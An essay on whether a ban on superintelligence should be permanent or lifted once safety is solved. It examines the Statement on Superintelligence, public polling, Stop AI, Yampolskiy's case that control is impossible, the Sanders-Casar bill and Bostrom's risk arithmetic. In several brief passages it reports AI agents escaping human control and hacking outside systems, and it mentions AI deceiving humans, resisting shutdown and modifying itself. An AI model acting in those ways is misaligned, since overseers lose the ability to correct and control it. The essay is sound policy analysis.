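# Should a ban on superintelligence be permanent, or lifted once safety is solved?

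## The kinds of ban, and what the public says about each

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet, but several leading AI companies have said they intend to build one, and a growing number of researchers, campaigners and legislators want governments to ban it. Some want the ban to be permanent, while others would lift it once somebody shows how to build superintelligence safely. Others have called for a pause of fixed length.

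Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as skilled humans across most cognitive tasks. It would be less capable than superintelligence, but some proposed bans cover it too. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its makers or users intend. Control means people's ability to direct, correct or shut down a system, whatever its goals. Operators may be able to switch off a system that has bad goals, and may be unable to stop one that has excellent goals. So it matters whether someone who asks for proof that superintelligence is "safe" means alignment or control.

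Several proposals cap training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). They use compute as a stand-in for capability because an inspector can estimate compute from the number of chips and the hours they will run, whereas nobody can tell in advance how capable the finished model will be. But better training methods get more capability out of the same number of operations, so a cap that looks strict today may be loose in a few years.

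### Permanent, conditional and time-limited bans

A permanent ban has no stated end date or condition for lifting it. The protest group Stop AI and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy want one. So do two members of the US Congress, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

A conditional ban stays in force until stated conditions are met. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, calls for one.

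A time-limited ban runs for a fixed period and then lapses or comes up for review. In a 2023 open letter, the same institute asked for something similar on a small scale, a six-month pause on advanced AI research. According to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, the letter did not affect the industry's pace. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ControlAI and PauseAI have since described bans that could end after a set time or once certain conditions are met.

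These labels describe what the drafters promise, and a ban might last longer or shorter than its label suggests. A later legislature can repeal a permanent ban, and a conditional ban is effectively permanent if nobody can meet its conditions. Much of the disagreement is over whether anyone can meet the conditions now proposed.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known conditional proposal is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025. Its single sentence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" two conditions hold. One is a "broad scientific consensus" that its development will be safe and controllable, and the other is "strong public buy-in". More than 1,000 people had signed it at the launch, and soon afterwards the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, put the number above 50,000.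 By late July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's own announcement, lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell alongside the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. The signatories also include former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice, retired admiral Mike Mullen, two evangelical leaders, a papal adviser on AI, five Nobel laureates, and Prince Harry and Meghan.

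This wide coalition does not agree on when the ban should end, as the quotations Hardin collected make fairly clear. Bengio writes about what scientists must work out "to safely advance toward superintelligence". The actor Stephen Fry sees "simply no need" to reach for it, because it would by definition be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If Fry is right about the definition, no amount of research could satisfy the first condition. Johnnie Moore, one of the evangelical leaders, calls the creation of superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous. By contrast, the blogger thezvi, who also signed, presented the ban as conditional in the title of a post, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

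All of them can sign because the words "not lifted before" make consensus and buy-in necessary for lifting the ban, but not sufficient. Governments would not have to lift it even if both conditions were met. Somebody who wants a permanent ban can therefore sign without agreeing that it should ever end, while somebody who wants a conditional ban gets no guarantee that it will.

Russell describes the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures on a technology that its developers say might cause human extinction. That seems right as a description of the first condition. Drug regulation works in much the same way. A company may not sell a medicine until trials support it, and few people would call this a ban on medicine. The second condition has no parallel in drug regulation, since regulators do not ask whether the public wants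 a new drug to exist before they approve it.

The first condition is also vague. The Statement does not define the scientific community whose consensus counts, or set a threshold for "broad". The community might be everyone who publishes on machine learning, including employees of the companies that want to build the system, or only people who study AI safety. If "broad" means near-unanimous, a small group of committed opponents could keep the ban in place indefinitely; if it means a clear majority, the ban could end over the objections of Hinton and Bengio. The Decoder describes a field already split on more basic matters, with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, arguing that today's large language models are overrated and heading for a dead end. Scientists would also have to agree that superintelligence *will* be developed safely, which is a forecast about particular developers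 and their habits, and harder to agree on than whether safe development is possible.

The definition of what would be banned also varies slightly. The Statement's preamble describes AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin's announcement uses "most". A regulator applying "most" would have to step in sooner.

The Center for AI Safety reports that the policy writer Dean Ball and others complained that the Statement said nothing specific about how to implement a moratorium, and that implementing one would be hard. The blogger Scott Alexander and others answered that a statement of consensus is useful because it motivates people to work out the details. Both points can be right, and the vagueness probably made the Statement's broad support possible, since any wording precise enough to enforce would have had to choose between Fry's position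 and Bengio's.

### How many people say "never"

Along with the Statement, the institute released a survey it had commissioned from Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is based on online interviews with 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The firm first described two technologies to respondents. "Expert-level AI" meant autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, which is close to AGI. "Superhuman AI" meant systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to superintelligence. The firm also told respondents that proponents expect benefits, that critics warn of risks, and that many AI researchers think the step from the first technology to the second could take months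 or even weeks.

Respondents then said how each should go ahead. The figures below come from Bryson Gillette and from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The 34% is the survey's combined 64% minus the people who answered "never".

| Answer | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
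| Develop it only once it is shown to be safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The familiar figure that 64% of Americans oppose building superhuman AI under current conditions is the sum of the first two rows, supporters of a permanent ban and supporters of a conditional one. The two groups differ by only four points, which is barely larger than the sampling error for 2,000 respondents, so the survey does not reliably show which group is bigger.

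Total opposition is seven points higher for superhuman AI than for expert-level AI, at 64% compared with 57%. The "never" group accounts for all of the net increase, growing by thirteen points while the "only once safe" group shrinks by six.

Public accounts of the survey have often omitted this split. Hardin presents the whole 64% as people who want to wait for scientific agreement on safety, which leaves out the 30% who did not want superintelligence at any point. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported the 30% separately. In Hardin's announcement, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, claims that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure counts everybody except the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible", so it includes the roughly one adult in nine who would let companies build superhuman AI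 through normal business processes, as well as everyone whose answer was ambiguous.

### How the alternative on offer moves the answer

In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, which conducts polling on AI for policymakers, reports a survey it wrote and ran on 10 and 11 June 2026. The survey drew 1,007 likely voters from opt-in web panels and had a margin of error of 4.2 points. Its main questions asked respondents to choose between two policies. Respondents preferred a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the same ban by 66% to 21%. They preferred standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%.

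The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the exact wording, which explains much of this. The ban would outlaw AI systems "more powerful than those currently in existence", but only "for the time being", and would allow stronger systems once further research had proved them safe. The survey did not include a permanent ban, so the 21% does not measure support for one. The ban was also far wider than the one in the Statement on Superintelligence, because it would have stopped even the next ordinary upgrade of a chatbot.

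The question described the rival option, safety standards, in generous terms. Companies would have to build in guardrails so that nobody could use their models to make bioweapons and the models could not escape human control. As described, either policy would protect a voter who fears losing control of AI, but the standards option would also give that voter the better chatbot. Advocates of a ban dispute that anyone knows how to make such guardrails work on a superintelligent system, and the question gave respondents no reason to doubt that they would work.

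The AI Policy Institute concludes that the support for a ban "reads like a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". Its results on data centres are consistent with this. When the alternative was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose a local ban on data centres, but support for an identically worded ban fell to 38% when the data centre came with guardrails.

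Still, another item in the same survey is evidence against reading the 66% as a rejection of bans. The institute asked people whether they agreed or disagreed that AI companies "should not build AI systems smarter than humans" until they can demonstrate control over them. 82% agreed and 8% disagreed. The statement doesn't use the words "ban" or "illegal", but it in substance describes a conditional ban on something close to superintelligence, and it drew almost four times the support of the ban in the forced choice. Part of the gap is probably due to format, since people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they are offered no alternative. Part of it must be due to scope, since a rule about AI smarter than humans restricts much less than a freeze at today's level.

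### After the summer of 2026

Pollsters returned to the subject in the summer of 2026, as reports accumulated of AI agents escaping human control and breaking into outside computer systems. In September, the firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders-Casar bill. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it, with 63% of Republicans in favour. This was the only poll of the season to use the word "permanently" about superintelligence. But the proposal paired a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on other advanced AI, and respondents had to support or oppose both together. Somebody who liked the pause and had no view on "permanently" would have answered yes. The 68% therefore doesn't show that support for a permanent ban has doubled from the 30% of a year earlier.

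Bryson Gillette polled on the question again in late September 2026, surveying 1,000 registered voters. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which the firm defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, and that 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The 58% has no time limit or condition, so it again mixes the two kinds of opponent. It also can't be compared with the earlier 64%, because both the question and the population surveyed changed.

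Other polls from these months measured general attitudes to AI more than views on superintelligence policy. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans are concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% favour independent safety standards for AI companies, though the university's Brian O'Neill added that people worry much more about humans using AI to harm others. Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% held that view, and Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) cites a different survey in which half of voters did. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* summarises the network's own poll as showing that people want to slow AI development but not stop it. That finding is about AI as a whole, and someone could consistently want both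 slower chatbot development and a permanent ban on superintelligence. The autumn 2025 survey is still the best evidence of how opinion splits between "never" and "not until it is safe", but it predates the incidents.

### What would count as public buy-in

Public buy-in in the Statement on Superintelligence is best understood as the public's informed consent to building superintelligence. The Statement gives no way to measure it. A government might rely on opinion polls, hold a referendum, or treat a vote in the legislature as sufficient, and these could easily give different results.

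The institute's survey offers a rough measure of buy-in, because Bryson Gillette sorted respondents into "bought in", "ambiguous" and "not bought in". On superhuman AI, 16% had bought in. If the first condition were met, with scientists agreeing that superintelligence would be safe, and the 34% who were waiting for this kept to their answer, buy-in would rise to about half of US adults. Adding every ambiguous respondent would bring it to two-thirds. That would still leave out the 30% who said "never". Many of them might soften once the scientists had agreed, and some of those waiting for proof might find another reason to refuse; answers to a hypothetical are weak evidence either way. But on these numbers, solving safety would not by itself produce buy-in that everyone would call *strong*.

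Informing people might not increase their support for superhuman AI. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can already do, and 72% of the high scorers were not bought in to superhuman AI, against 49% of the low scorers. The test included AI's ability to deceive humans and to avoid being shut down, so a high score partly reflects prior awareness of the risks. People who described themselves as having advanced or expert knowledge leaned the other way, and 46% of them supported unrestricted development. Anyone who wants to require informed consent therefore has to decide which of these groups counts as informed.

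Asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, respondents put international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies ahead of technology companies, which came fourth. One in five trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle surveyed 2,000 US adults for the research organisation RAND and found very strong support for monitoring AI. They note that the question of whom the public would trust to do the monitoring has received little attention.

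Nearly all of this evidence is American. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* shows concern growing in Britain too, but a worried person could support any of the three kinds of ban. The Statement on Superintelligence refers to "public" buy-in without naming a country, and its preamble lists human extinction among the dangers. On a strict reading, Americans' consent alone would not be enough to lift the ban.

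## The argument that superintelligence should never be built

People can close a power station that turns out to be dangerous, but they might be unable to switch off a system far cleverer than they are. Advocates of a permanent ban therefore argue that a superintelligence would have to be safe from its first day and stay safe for as long as it ran. They add that no test or proof can establish this in advance, and that a single failure could kill everyone. They conclude that no evidence could ever justify building one.

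If the argument that superintelligence should never be built is right, legislators might as well make the ban permanent. The argument's most disputable step is the one about tests and proofs.

### Stop AI's proposal

Stop AI, whose members barricade the entrances of AI companies, argues in its written proposal that no experiment can show that AGI "will stay safe forever", so even the hope of a cure for cancer is no reason to build it. The group defines AGI as AI more intelligent than any one human in all domains, which is closer to superintelligence than to the level of a skilled human.

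Experiments can't prove that a superintelligence will be safe forever, but they can't prove that of anything else either. No series of tests can show that a bridge will stand forever, and people build bridges anyway, because a collapse kills a limited number of people and engineers learn from it. Superintelligence is different because its failure might be total and irreversible. Even then, the conclusion that it should never be built also requires the premise that no benefit could be worth any chance of extinction, however small. Someone who would accept a one-in-a-billion chance needs to know how large the chance is, and tests can help estimate it even though they can't prove permanent safety.

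Stop AI's demands go well beyond superintelligence. It wants governments to destroy every existing general-purpose model, which it defines as anything at or above the level of GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023. Governments would also disband the companies that make such models and track computer hardware as they now track supplies for nuclear weapons. The group wants to outlaw all AI-generated text, images, audio and video too, mostly because of fraud, pornography and copyright rather than the risk of extinction.

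A proposed US federal agency would protect the public from AI. Its members could not profit from AI and would need enough expertise to judge new developments without a company's help. "Most importantly", according to the proposal, they must believe that the control problem is impossible to solve, since otherwise they would not take the steps that a permanent ban requires.

That last demand is hard to defend. Officials routinely enforce laws whose rationale they doubt, so a permanent ban depends more on inspectors being diligent than on their believing in it. And if somebody found a way to control a superintelligence, the people best placed to recognise it would have been hired because they were sure no such way could exist. The demand makes sense as a protection against industry capture, but the rule against profiting from AI already addresses that.

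### Yampolskiy's case that control is impossible

A developer might try to prove mathematically that a system is safe instead of relying on experiments, but Roman Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, argues that this cannot work either. His 2024 book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* is named after three limits that he thinks apply to any sufficiently advanced system.

He uses "unexplainable" to mean that no account of the system's decisions can be both completely accurate and simple enough for a person to understand. He uses "unpredictable" to mean that people cannot reliably foresee the system's actions, even if they know its goal. In chess, anyone who could foresee every move of a stronger player would play at least as well as that player. But a spectator who can't predict a single move by a chess program can still predict that it will beat a beginner. Safety depends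 on predicting the outcome, which may be possible for someone who knows the system's goal.

Yampolskiy explains what he means by "uncontrollable" with the example of a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, in the middle of the motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over to the hard shoulder first. An aligned car works out that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next services. Under delegated control, the car decides for itself what is good for the passenger, without waiting for an order. The less the car relies on the passenger's literal orders, the safer the ride is and the less control the passenger has. Yampolskiy concludes that no arrangement gives people both complete safety and complete control.

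The mathematical part of the case draws on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a second program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong about that program. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to all questions about what programs compute, except those with the same answer for every program. Whether a program will ever harm a person seems to be a question of this kind. If it is, nobody can write a general test that correctly sorts all possible AI systems into safe and unsafe.

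However, a developer doesn't need a general test. Turing and Rice ruled out a single procedure that works for every possible program, but a developer may still be able to prove something about one particular program, especially one designed with the proof in mind. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that only prints one word will stop. Xavier Leroy and colleagues have proved the correctness of most of a working compiler, the software that translates code into machine instructions, because they designed it to be provable. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, concedes the point for simple cases, writing that a fixed program that plays noughts and crosses "is in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe".

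A superintelligence would be much harder to verify than a program that plays noughts and crosses. A proof needs an exact statement of what is to be proved, and nobody has exactly defined "safe for humanity". Developers train today's models rather than writing them line by line, so there is no readable design to check. A system that rewrites itself replaces the program its makers verified with an unverified one. These are good reasons to expect the problem to be extremely difficult, but they don't prove it impossible.

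Yampolskiy quotes a version of this objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. Yudkowsky argues that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every design anyone will ever think of, so one counterexample would refute it. He thought it more likely that the problem can be solved but that "no one will get around to solving it in time". That belief makes a ban just as urgent as Yampolskiy's does, but it supports a conditional ban rather than a permanent one.

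Yampolskiy also argues that the burden of proof lies with those who think the control problem can be solved. Computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before investing in it, he argues, and nobody has shown that this one is, even in principle. This is a fair criticism of companies that assume they will solve it, but it doesn't show that the problem is unsolvable. Yampolskiy is also inconsistent about how much he has established. He writes in the introduction that "the AI Control Problem is not solvable", but in the next section he grants that nobody currently knows its status "with any degree of confidence". The second remark may describe the field before his paper, but the first is still stronger than his arguments support.

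His conclusion is also narrower than the slogan. He analyses only the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and finds that people can hope for "Safer AI" at best, never AI that is 100% safe. He adds that anything short of 100% is not good enough when the danger is extinction. No theorem about computer programs could show that, because it is a judgement about how much risk people should accept, and it depends on how far short of 100% the system would fall.

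### Small risks over a long time

Yampolskiy answers that small risks accumulate. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he compared a controllable superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, calling it a "perpetual safety machine". Developers of ordinary software fix mistakes as they appear, but a superintelligence would have to make vast numbers of decisions indefinitely without a fatal mistake.

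Suppose the chance of a catastrophic failure is 1% each year, independent of other years. The chance of getting through a century without one is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or about 37%, so the chance of catastrophe is about 63%. At 0.1% a year, the risk is about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. Keeping the risk below 1% over a century requires a yearly risk of about 0.01% or lower. With any constant yearly risk, however small, catastrophe becomes almost certain over a long enough period.

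The assumption that the annual risk stays constant matters a great deal. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never reaches 2%, however long the system runs. The annual risk might well fall, because engineers would learn from experience and a well-behaved superintelligence could help improve its own safeguards. It might also rise as the system rewrites itself or as more developers build their own. The arithmetic shows that a safety case has to cover the long run and that a reassuring first year is poor evidence, but it doesn't show that the long run must go badly.

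Yampolskiy has accepted a conditional pause. In the same interview, he said that a pause on AI development should depend on capabilities rather than time, and should last until developers can demonstrate specified safety abilities. He expects this pause to become a permanent ban because he predicts that developers will never be able to meet the condition. Someone who thinks they will meet it could vote for the same conditional law.

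### Keep the Future Human

In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, instead draws the line using three qualities of an AI system. Autonomy is the ability to act without supervision, generality is the range of tasks a system can do, and intelligence is its skill at them. Many useful systems have one or two of these. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is extremely skilled, but it does only one job and doesn't act autonomously. Aguirre thinks the danger lies in systems that combine high levels of all three, because those could replace people altogether and escape their control.

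He would enforce the line partly through hard limits on computation. No developer could use more than 10^27 FLOP to train a model, or run one at more than 10^20 operations a second. The second limit is needed because a modest model can achieve more if it runs very fast or in many copies. Developers would also face strict legal liability, with the heaviest burden on systems that combine the three qualities. He wants what he calls tool AI instead of AGI: powerful systems for science, medicine, education and better public decisions, which people direct and can switch off.

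Aguirre's scheme would prohibit systems above set limits until states agree internationally to raise those limits, so it is not final, although his metaphor of closing the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence sounds that way. He sets no date for that decision, and he specifies who would make it more clearly than what would have to be true first.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and published the text on 23 September. It combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The pause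 would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

Individuals who violate the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face forced dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compares these penalties to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

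The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence between the announcement and the bill. The summary's definition covered AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so, which describes AGI. Axios notes that OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day of the announcement, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as AGI. The first definition might therefore have covered a product already on the market. By Stan's account, the published bill covers only systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. This is narrower, but it still doesn't require a system to greatly outperform all humans at essentially everything, so one slightly better than people at 60% of tasks would seem to qualify.

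Both versions also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, whatever its general abilities. That part of the definition matches the danger more closely, because a system that excelled at biology and hacking could be lethal even if it were bad at other tasks.

The bill's broadest provision covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that could lead to superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists among them the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Another is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile commentary by Del Schlangen in a libertarian magazine, nobody could develop,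 possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of the six traits, and the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations.

Schlangen's main objection is that AI already in use has these traits, by the sponsors' own account. In announcing the bill, they warned that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. The objection seems right, and it casts some doubt on Casar's assurance, reported by Roll Call, that the bill would not pause all AI systems. The sponsors have a partial answer. According to their summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a developer might make a model legal again by removing the prohibited trait. That may be feasible for knowledge of nerve agents, but it is harder to see how anyone could remove the ability to do AI research from a model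 that is good at programming and mathematics.

The sponsors' reasons don't obviously require a permanent ban. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cites recent cases of AI agents escaping human control, along with past promises by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to halt if their technology outran their safeguards. The incidents show that companies cannot control their systems now, but they could still learn how, and the promises to halt were all conditional. Sanders wants to ban systems "that humanity cannot fully control". That describes every superintelligence if Yampolskiy is right, but if he is wrong, the bill would also ban superintelligence that people could control, because its definitions depend mainly on what a system can do. Supporters also differ on how long the ban should last. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, called a ban a positive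 change "for the foreseeable future", in a statement quoted in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

The bill, now numbered S. 5493, is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, Fortune reports. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. In November Casar, one of the permanent ban's two sponsors, suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, covering only recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. He thought it might attract some Republicans. He described this restriction, the likeliest successor to the permanent ban, as conditional, saying in the interview to which Reason links that such development should not go unabated "until we have better control on the situation".

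### Whether a permanent ban could hold

A cap on training compute allows more capable systems as methods improve, whereas a ban defined by capability does not go out of date. Stop AI would begin by destroying any neural network trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, roughly the amount it gives for GPT-4, and would then lower the cap to 10^12 FLOP to guard against better algorithms.

The new cap would be ten trillion times lower. How long that margin would last depends on how quickly methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would fit under the new cap in about 27 years, since 3^27 is close to ten trillion. If the compute falls sixfold a year, it would fit in about 17 years.

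| Years from now | Compute needed, falling threefold a year | Compute needed, falling sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| 5 | 4 × 10^22 | 1 × 10^21 |
| 10 | 2 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^17 |
| 17 | 8 × 10^16 | 6 × 10^11 |
| 27 | 1 × 10^12 | 1 × 10^4 |

The bottom right-hand figure is absurd, because nobody could train anything like GPT-4 with ten thousand operations. Progress at that rate would have to stop long before then. A serious ban would also slow progress, because researchers find better methods partly by running large experiments. For both reasons, 17 and 27 years are best treated as the short end of the range.

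A cap of 10^12 operations is probably far lower than Stop AI intends. The group justifies the figure by comparing it to IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011 and which the group credits with 80 teraFLOPs. That is a speed, 80 trillion operations per second, whereas the cap is a total for all of training. Watson would have reached the cap in about an eightieth of a second. Training a network of 100,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to read handwritten digits, a standard student exercise, takes about 10^12 operations if it goes through 60,000 images some 28 times. The proposal is meant to allow specialised AI tools, but a cap this low would eliminate nearly all of them.

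Higher compute caps are less burdensome but become ineffective sooner. Suppose that some dangerous capability needs 10^29 FLOP today, a hundred times Aguirre's limit. If that requirement fell threefold annually, it would drop below the limit in a little over four years. If it fell sixfold annually, it would do so in under three. Regulators could keep lowering the cap, but each reduction would restrict more ordinary software and more people with ordinary computers. A permanent compute cap therefore needs an authority that keeps tightening it for as long as methods improve.

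The ban would also need to work everywhere. The Sanders-Casar bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department to pursue international agreements. Stop AI hopes to stop development in the United States first, by drawing 3.5% of the population into peaceful protest. It then hopes to help people in China and Russia resist their own governments, though it admits that success there is not guaranteed.

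Yampolskiy's arithmetic also applies to the ban. If there is a 1% chance each year that some government repeals it, cheats or fails to notice a hidden project, the chance that it fails within a century is again 63%. Advocates can fairly reply that a ban that collapses after sixty years still gives people sixty years they would not otherwise have had. But those years are worth much more if researchers spend them learning how to control a superintelligence, and Stop AI would staff its regulator with people who are certain this is impossible.

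## The argument that never building it would be a catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has warned for more than twenty years that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, but he also thinks never building it would be a disaster. Many longtermists, who hold that the effects of today's choices on the distant future matter enormously, agree with him on both points.

### The cost of delay and the cost of never

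Bostrom (2003) estimated in *Astronomical Waste* how many lives humanity forgoes by settling space later than it could. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10^13 stars. An advanced civilisation might run computers around each star at 10^42 operations a second, and simulating one human mind might take 10^17 operations a second. The supercluster could then support about 10^38 simulated people at a time. If each lives for a century, humanity forgoes 10^38 lives for every century of delay, or roughly 10^29 a second. Even with only biological humans, ten billion around each star, the figure is more than ten trillion lives a second.

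Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, because delay loses only the earliest of those lives, whereas extinction loses them all. Galaxies last for billions of years. If good lives could continue for a billion years, raising the probability that they will by one percentage point is worth a delay of 1% of that time, or ten million years. A thousand-year ban on superintelligence would therefore be worth the delay if it cut the risk of extinction by one ten-thousandth of a percentage point.

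If people need superintelligence to reach that future, a permanent ban would prevent all of it. So Bostrom's reasoning supports a very long conditional ban but counts strongly against a permanent one.

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) lists permanent stagnation alongside extinction as a kind of existential catastrophe. Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, meaning economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible level. The people in such a world might be free, healthy and content, but Bostrom would still call it a catastrophe because humanity would never achieve what it could have.

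Bostrom's 2003 calculation is about technology in general, and a civilisation without superintelligence might still reach other stars. But on his numbers, biological people around every star would total only about 10^23, a million-billionth of the simulated population. Anyone who doubts that simulated minds are conscious could still regard those 10^23 people as nearly all that is at stake.

*Existential catastrophe* is a less neutral term than it sounds. *Democratising Risk*, a critical study of research on existential risk, describes Bostrom's definitions as "techno-utopian" and notes that they remain the most popular. Someone who doesn't share his picture of a good future has little reason to put a stable, happy civilisation in the same category as extinction.

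### How good is a future without superintelligence?

Suppose a successful superintelligence is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and a future without superintelligence is worth *v*. If the chance that building it causes extinction is *p*, building it is worth 1 − *p* on average. This is better than never building it only if *p* is below 1 − *v*.

Someone who thinks people could have nine-tenths of a good future without superintelligence sets *v* at 0.9 and should refuse any risk of 10% or more. Someone who thinks they would have only a hundredth of it sets *v* at 0.01 and should accept any risk below 99%. These two people could agree on every technical question, including that the risk is 50%, and still disagree about whether to build superintelligence. Much of the dispute about permanence is about *v*, on which AI researchers have no special expertise.

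They may disagree less once waiting is an option. Suppose the risk is 20% today and twenty years of research would reduce it to 5%. Ignoring any losses from the delay, building now is worth 0.8 and building later is worth 0.95. Never building is better than building now at *v* = 0.9 and worse at *v* = 0.01, but waiting and then building is the best choice in both cases. Both people should therefore support a conditional ban today.

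If research stalled with the risk stuck at 20%, the first person would make the ban permanent and the second would lift it. So even if Yampolskiy is right that nobody can make superintelligence safe enough, a permanent ban follows only for people who think a future without superintelligence would be reasonably good.

### The case from people now alive

Delaying superintelligence is a very small loss to a longtermist and a very large one to someone who is dying. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper by Bostrom (2026), takes what philosophers call a person-affecting perspective, considering only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks that superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette,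 as critics often do.

In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. After a successful launch, everyone would permanently have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch would kill everyone at once. On these assumptions, an immediate launch raises average life expectancy as long as the risk of failure is below about 97%.

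This is the same break-even formula, with *v* equal to 40 divided by 1,400, or about 0.03. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, *v* would be 40 divided by 60, and the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

Bostrom then assumes developers can wait while safety research cuts the risk by a fixed proportion each year. The table gives the delay that maximises average life expectancy.

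| Yearly cut in risk | 5% risk at start | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |

The 31.4 years corrects a misprint, which a reader found by rerunning Bostrom's formula.

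If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it by about two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people die during that year and lose their 80% chance of a very long life, which also comes to about two points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, so the best delay is only eight months, and the risk at launch is still about 19%.

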